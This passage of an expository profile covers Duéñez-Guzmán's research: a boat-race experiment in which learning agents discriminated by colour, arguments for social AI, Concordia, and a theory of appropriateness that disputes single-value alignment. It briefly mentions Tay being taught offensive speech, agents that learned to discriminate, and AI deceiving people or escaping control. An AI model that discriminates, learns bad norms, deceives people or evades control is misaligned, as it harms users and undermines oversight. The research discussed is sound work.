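- An aware reciprocator also watches the other pairs, and from the second round on chooses only known cooperators.
- An omniscient player knows from the start who will cooperate.

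The unconditional chooser earns an average of 3*ρ* points per round, which comes to 12 over eight rounds when *ρ* is one half. The omniscient player earns 3 every round, for a total of 24. The aware reciprocator risks a defector only in the first round, so it earns 1.5 on average in that round and 3 in each of the other seven, for a total of 22.5.

The reciprocator's total takes slightly more work. Each defector it meets costs it 3 points, once. It meets one defector half the time, a second a quarter of the time, and so on, which over eight rounds comes to 255/256 of a defector on average. It therefore earns about 24 − 2.99 = 21.01. For *k* rounds, where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation and *S* the payoff for cooperating alone, the general formula is

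*kR* − [(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*] × [1 − (1 − *ρ*)*ᵏ*] × (*R* − *S*)

The same formulas give the payoffs for a shorter game, and for a population where colour is a better guide:

| Strategy | 2 rounds, *ρ* = 0.5 | 8 rounds, *ρ* = 0.5 | 8 rounds, *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional chooser | 3 | 12 | 19.2 |
| Reciprocator | 3.75 | 21.0 | 23.25 |
| Aware reciprocator | 4.5 | 22.5 | 23.4 |
| Omniscient player | 6 | 24 | 24 |

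Learning about individuals is more useful in longer games. Over eight rounds, the aware reciprocator beats the unconditional chooser by 10.5 points when colour does not predict cooperation, but by only 4.2 when 80% of the preferred colour cooperate. If all of them cooperated, the advantage would vanish. A strong correlation between colour and behaviour therefore makes discrimination advantageous and removes much of the benefit of learning about individuals.

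### The boat race

To see what learning agents would do, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a game based on David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat. Six players race back and forth across a river to reach apples on the far bank. Each boat needs two rowers. If both cooperate by paddling, the boat moves one square every three steps. A player can also defect by flailing, which gives the boat a 10% chance of moving at each step and makes a partner who is paddling lose half a point.

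The payoffs showed that this was a Stag Hunt. A player who joined three paddlers and two flailers earned about 800 by paddling and 490 by flailing, but flailing earned more when paddlers were rare.

Each player is purple or teal and wears a badge of four dark or white pixels. The badge identifies the player within an episode, which is a series of two or eight races, and changes for the next episode. Before each race, the players have time to move around and choose a partner.

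The researchers first trained bots to paddle or flail by rewarding one behaviour and penalising the other. They then assembled 11 populations of 20 bots, each with ten cooperators and ten defectors, and ten bots of each colour. The populations differed only in how colour was linked to behaviour. At one extreme, every purple bot cooperated and every teal bot defected; in the middle, colour did not predict behaviour; at the other extreme, the colours were reversed. Each new learner trained in one population, with five of its bots at a time.

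The learners used either A3C, a standard algorithm, or V-MPO, a more advanced one. Each came with or without an LSTM, a component that lets a network carry information from one moment to the next. After training, each learner played 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour. Choosing by colour no longer helped, so a learner that still did so had acquired the habit in training.

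The authors measured this with a discrimination index, calculated from how often the learner shared a boat with each type of bot in a given race:

*D* = |*PC* − *TC*| + |*PD* − *TD*| − |*PC* − *PD*| − |*TC* − *TD*|

*PC* is the number of purple cooperators the learner rowed with, *TD* the number of teal defectors, and so on. Suppose a learner rows with 20 purple cooperators, 20 purple defectors, 5 teal cooperators and 5 teal defectors over 50 episodes. Its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30, which means it chose by colour. If it had rowed with 20 cooperators and 5 defectors of each colour, the index would be −30. In simulations, players who chose at random usually scored between −10 and 10, and those who always chose by colour between 28 and 48.

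The average scores were:

| Agent | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

The lowest averages, which look close to random choice, combine learners from strongly and weakly biased populations. Learners from highly biased populations consistently favoured a colour, and some came close to the maximum possible score. Even V-MPO with memory and eight races did not reliably ignore colour.

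The index rose roughly in line with the bias in training. The mathematical model had predicted a jump, because an agent that maximises reward should fully exploit any correlation it can detect. Duéñez-Guzmán and his colleagues suggest that the learners were hedging, since the five bots in an episode might not reflect the whole population. If the same held elsewhere, even a small reduction in the bias of a training population would reduce discrimination somewhat.

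### Why memory helped only a little

An agent without memory can't connect the badge it sees with what the wearer did in the last race, so colour is the only clue it can use. An agent with memory can avoid a partner who did badly, which would explain why its index fell between the first race and the last while the other agents' index rose.

But using the badges is hard to learn, because they are small and change every episode. The agent can't memorise which badge is good, so it has to learn to read the badge, watch the rowing, and look for the same badge before the next race. Colour is easy to see and, in a biased population, means the same thing in every episode. Under the model's payoffs, an agent that already chooses by colour in such a population has little to gain from using the badges.

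Weak incentives can't fully explain this. In unbiased populations, agents could choose well only by learning about individuals, yet the learners from those populations still showed only a slight preference for choosing by behaviour. Overall, the agents with memory behaved more like the model's unconditional chooser than like its reciprocator. This surprised the authors, who had expected better.

Scores were lower in longer episodes, which had eight races. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated interaction reduces the incentive to discriminate. However, the scores were already lower in the first race, before any agent had a partner to remember, and they were lower even for agents without memory, so something other than remembering partners must account for at least part of the drop.

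### What the boat race leaves out

"Statistical discrimination in learning agents" makes claims only about statistical discrimination, which it says almost certainly contributes to discrimination in human societies, though nobody knows how much. The model leaves out hostility towards a group, favouritism towards one's own, and effects that build up over generations. The paper states that it does not offer a solution to racism or sexism.

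The experimenters decided which bots would defect, and no bot could change its behaviour after others had shunned it. The experiment therefore can't show how a difference between groups arises, or whether discrimination makes it worse. The learners' habit carried over to the unbiased population, where it was useless, but they did not keep training there, so the results don't show how long it would have lasted.

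The learners were also tiny, even for 2021, with two layers for processing images, two layers of 64 units and, in the versions with memory, an LSTM of 128 units. They were trained only on the boat race. Their scores are a poor guide to how a language model would choose partners, because a language model has much more capacity to track individuals but also brings associations from the human writing it was trained on.

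## The argument for social intelligence and appropriate behaviour in AI

Duéñez-Guzmán's most general claim about AI is that it may need societies of agents to keep improving. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, make the case from biology and earlier AI research, without new experiments. He is the first of five authors, all of whom contributed ideas and text. The argument has three premises:

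1. Progress in AI is coming to depend on generating new data. Models improve with more training data, but a fixed dataset limits what they can learn. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result.
2. A learner on its own tends to stop producing new data. A reinforcement learning agent creates data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it ends up repeating whatever works. A language model that trains naively on its own output loses the rarer kinds of text.
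3. Agents that interact can keep producing new data, because each one's behaviour changes what the others experience. When one finds a better strategy, the others have a new problem to solve.

Duéñez-Guzmán and his co-authors hope this leads to compounding innovation, in which each innovation creates the conditions for more. A lone agent usually has to divide its effort between using what it knows and exploring, and its designer must decide where it should explore. With compounding innovation, using a discovery changes the environment, and the resulting change guides further exploration. Human science and technology have developed this way for millennia. The authors admit that current multi-agent algorithms have not, so the evidence for their third premise comes mainly from evolution and human culture.

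### Three sources in biology

The simplest source is collective living, where animals affect each other just by being nearby. As cheetahs became faster, their prey had to become faster too, which put more pressure on the cheetahs. Game-playing programs use the same effect when they train against themselves. A beginner that played only grandmasters would never win, so it would have no reward to learn from, but a copy of itself always plays at the right level.

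However, such arms races eventually stop giving agents new experience. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a few strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Competition for food or space, the idea behind Malthusian reinforcement learning, also pushes agents to try new things, but it often leaves them unable to reach outcomes that require cooperation.

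Social relationships add variety, because individuals recognise each other and remember past interactions. Male chimpanzees groom their allies to maintain coalitions, which affect their rank and their chances of mating. Once animals can return favours, they can also cheat, learn to detect cheats and learn to avoid detection, and each step favours better social reasoning. They can also copy each other's discoveries. But copying is easier than inventing, so imitators can displace innovators until there is little new to copy. AI systems that learn by imitation have a related problem, because the behaviour they learn must already be in their data.

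The third source is major evolutionary transitions, in which separate units combine into a larger one, as single cells did when they formed animals. The larger unit can coordinate its members by controlling the signals they receive. If each member would lose by cooperating alone, a shared signal can solve this social dilemma by getting them all to start cooperating at the same time.

But the group may simplify its members to control them. Duéñez-Guzmán and his co-authors write that intelligent units may be more useful, "but simpler units are more easily controlled." A cell that finds a new way to multiply can become a cancer, and a worker bee that lays her own eggs takes resources from the colony, so bodies and colonies evolve ways to police their members, even though policing uses resources too. Over time the members lose abilities. Mitochondria now depend on genes in the cell nucleus, and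 the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. A transition can therefore suppress the variety that further innovation needs.

The authors think human culture largely escapes this trap. Language lets people build on discoveries that no single brain could hold, and institutions give selfish people reasons to cooperate. People also move between overlapping groups instead of becoming parts of one organism, so they can specialise without losing their general intelligence.

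They propose combining all these mechanisms in AI, engineering some parts, such as curiosity, and letting others emerge. Each mechanism has had only partial success alone, and the authors do not show that the combination would do better. Simplification also creates a conflict, because the changes that make a society of agents easier to control may make it less inventive.

### What a proof by AI agents shows

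In December 2026, Google DeepMind released two number theory papers. The longer one proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, and the other puts an upper limit on a related quantity. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes both papers to Cogentic, a system in which many AI agents work together.

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. This can fail in some larger number systems, called imaginary quadratic fields, and the class group measures how badly. Cohen and Lenstra's 1984 conjecture predicts, among other things, the average number of elements of the class group that give the identity (the group's equivalent of 1) when raised to the fifth power. That average is exactly 2, as Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding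 result for third powers in 1971, but for fifth powers they could not even show that the average was finite.

The agents ran on an unreleased version of Gemini 4 and had one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

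The proof supports the premise about new data, since no training set contained it. It is much weaker evidence that interaction produces new data. The agents may have succeeded because they worked together, because the underlying model was strong, or because developers can train models on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a single agent the same model, proof checker and amount of computation. No such comparison for this proof appears to be public.

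A proof checker also weakens the premise that a lone learner runs out of new data. A single system could propose proofs, keep those that pass and train on them, and it would not soon run out of mathematics to work on. The argument for social interaction is therefore more persuasive for skills such as negotiation, where no program can check the answer and the difficulty comes from other people.

The proof also does not establish compounding innovation, in which one discovery would lead the agents to the next. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) covers a series of results, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

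### How people judge what is appropriate

Duéñez-Guzmán also co-authored *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (December 2024), which is about how AI should behave rather than how capable it can become. Its argument explicitly does not depend on groups of specialised agents being more capable. Leibo led the paper and Duéñez-Guzmán was ninth of its 14 authors, so it presents a joint position he endorsed rather than his own theory.

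Behaviour is appropriate when it fits what is expected in a particular context, community and role. A man may joke about his own father's faults, but it is inappropriate for a friend to agree too heartily. Similarly, an AI assistant for comedy writing can use language that would be unsuitable in one for kindergarten teachers.

To explain how people make these judgements, the authors borrow three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen:

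- What kind of situation is this?
- What kind of person am I?
- What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

People rarely ask themselves these questions deliberately. The authors suggest that the brain works somewhat like a language model, taking memories and the present situation and producing a likely continuation. In an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, an airline cancels Martha's connecting flight in Dallas, and she phones an old friend there without hesitating. If she were stranded in Tokyo, she would hesitate to phone a former exchange student she knew equally well. She would like to see him too, but she doesn't know how he or his partner would react.

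Norms guide behaviour among strangers. In this theory, a norm exists when people throughout a society habitually approve of a behaviour or disapprove of the alternative, and do so because others have done so before. Any expression of approval or disapproval counts as a sanction, including gossip, a car horn or a court's verdict. The authors define sensitivity to disapproval like this:

*p*(*a* | *z*(*o*, *m′*)) < *p*(*a* | *z*(*o*, *m*))

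Here *p* is the probability that someone takes action *a*, *o* is what they currently observe, and *m* is what they remember. *m′* is the same memory, except that in it somebody disapproved when a person did something like *a*. The function *z* combines the observation and the memories into a picture of the situation. The inequality means that people become less likely to do something after learning that others disapproved of it.

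In Duéñez-Guzmán's earlier models, punishment worked by reducing the offender's payoff. Here, people can learn from a sanction just by hearing about it, even if someone else was criticised. Each sanction also sets a precedent for more sanctions, so newcomers learn both the rule and how to enforce it. One person can't change a norm alone, but in one cited experiment a minority of about 25% was enough to tip a whole group to a new convention.

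### Many standards instead of one

Alignment usually means getting an AI to pursue the goals or values that people intend. "A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence" criticises much of this work for assuming that people share one underlying set of values for AI to discover and serve. Its main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

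They reply that some disagreements would remain however long people thought about them. Societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures, customs and habits of tolerance. A single standard for AI would either impose one group's values on the rest or make the AI so bland that it suited nobody.

They would rather have many AIs with different standards. The company providing a base model would be responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities and app developers would adapt copies for their own purposes. One model could power both a technical support app and a comedy app, and users would show which standard they expected by choosing an app. Each copy could keep learning from its users' approval and disapproval, and from watching them sanction each other.

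An AI that learns norms from people can learn bad ones. A group of users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to speak offensively, so the authors suggest testing newly learned norms before they take effect. An AI could judge context better if it knew a user's age, gender or race, but the authors warn that it might learn to discriminate, and cite Duéñez-Guzmán's boat-race study.

Their criticism of alignment is strongest against the search for one shared morality, and weaker against attempts to stop AI from deceiving people or escaping control, which people with very different values could support. The authors reply that even the goal of preventing AI from killing everyone is controversial, because it competes with other uses of money and attention. But people can agree that this outcome would be a disaster while disagreeing about how much to spend on preventing it.

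The authors also argue that older fears about badly specified goals are less realistic for modern AI, because it learned common sense by imitating people. This argument fits the models of 2024 better than today's, which developers also train extensively with reinforcement learning.

### Unjust and conflicting norms

An AI that learns whatever its community approves of will also learn that community's injustices. The authors concede that appropriate does not mean morally good. Many societies considered slavery appropriate, and women still do more than their share of thankless tasks at work because people expect them to. Punishment can also sustain a bad state, as the earlier models of corruption showed.

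Norms can also conflict. If the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but everyone drives at 75, then according to the theory a driver weighs the two norms and may choose differently on different days. This may describe drivers well, but it doesn't settle which speed the designer of a self-driving car should choose.

The authors reply that norms change, and that people demand reform out of a sense of who they are and what is right. Laws can speed this up. US states legalised gay marriage at different times, and a study the authors cite found that legalisation itself changed attitudes. For AI, they rely on the base model's safeguards, government standards and users' freedom to leave a community whose standards they dislike.

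Suppose an extremist network instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. The authors say there is no single answer to whether the base model's provider should prevent this, and suggest involving many groups in writing the policy. This is candid, but it brings back the problem they wanted to avoid, because whoever sets the base model's safeguards must choose some values that apply to everyone, including people who reject them. Leaving also does little to protect people whose friends are all in the same community, as the authors partly acknowledge when they discuss how hard it can be to switch.

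### Concordia

The group's simulator for language-model agents puts the same three questions to work. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, introduced it as Concordia. Duéñez-Guzmán was sixth of the ten authors. Suppose a character called Alex has $6 and wakes up hungry. A turn might go like this:

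1. A program called the Game Master, after the narrator in tabletop role-playing games, sends Alex's program a description of the scene in ordinary English.
2. Alex's program retrieves relevant memories and uses a language model to summarise Alex's character, plans and situation.
3. It asks the model what Alex would do next, and the model returns "Alex makes breakfast".
4. The Game Master decides whether this is possible, writes down what happens, and updates any quantities the researchers are tracking, such as money. If Alex had tried to buy a $10 breakfast, it could have rejected the purchase.
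5. The Game Master sends the characters new observations and advances the clock.

Unlike the agents in Melting Pot, Alex doesn't need a score to maximise. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) presents this as an advantage for studying behaviour such as gossiping or negotiating arbitrary norms, which is hard to express as rewards. But a believable simulation may still misrepresent how people behave. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that researchers had not agreed on when such results apply to real life, and that answering this question was the field's highest priority.

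The 2024 contest used Concordia to test cooperation with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, published in December 2025 with Duéñez-Guzmán among its 18 main authors, reports how 25 teams did. Their agents had to haggle over prices, agree on a pub, negotiate an alliance between villages, play reality-show games and organise a strike. The strike is a social dilemma because wages rise for everyone if enough workers join, but each worker is tempted to keep earning while the others strike.

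The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the theory of appropriateness, disapproval of such behaviour keeps norms going.

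These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. To keep the contest fair, every team had to use Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters that sometimes failed to produce meaningful answers. Several participants also said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

### AI personhood and his own views

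The appropriateness paper also considers AI systems whose owners nobody can identify. It suggests that some could be required to register as legal persons, as companies do, so that courts have someone to hold responsible. Duéñez-Guzmán's collaborators Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) develop this idea much further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, which he did not co-author.

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up as it finds useful, without first settling whether an AI is conscious. On this view, an AI could have responsibilities without a right to vote. Courts can already seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an AI's operating funds in the same way. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for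 a different reason, to recognise the local Māori people's duties to it as an ancestor.

In his 2022 interview with DeepMind, Duéñez-Guzmán said that AI would do the most good if its benefits were "shared broadly" instead of going to a tiny number of people, and that designers should build systems that empower people and give more of them access to technology. He also wanted AI to cope better with change. He pointed out that people don't forget what a fridge is for when someone rearranges the furniture, but artificial systems struggled with changes like that.

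He thought society had to decide collectively what kind of AI to create. He said that whatever people build must be safe and beneficial, but that this is particularly hard without a perfect definition of those terms.
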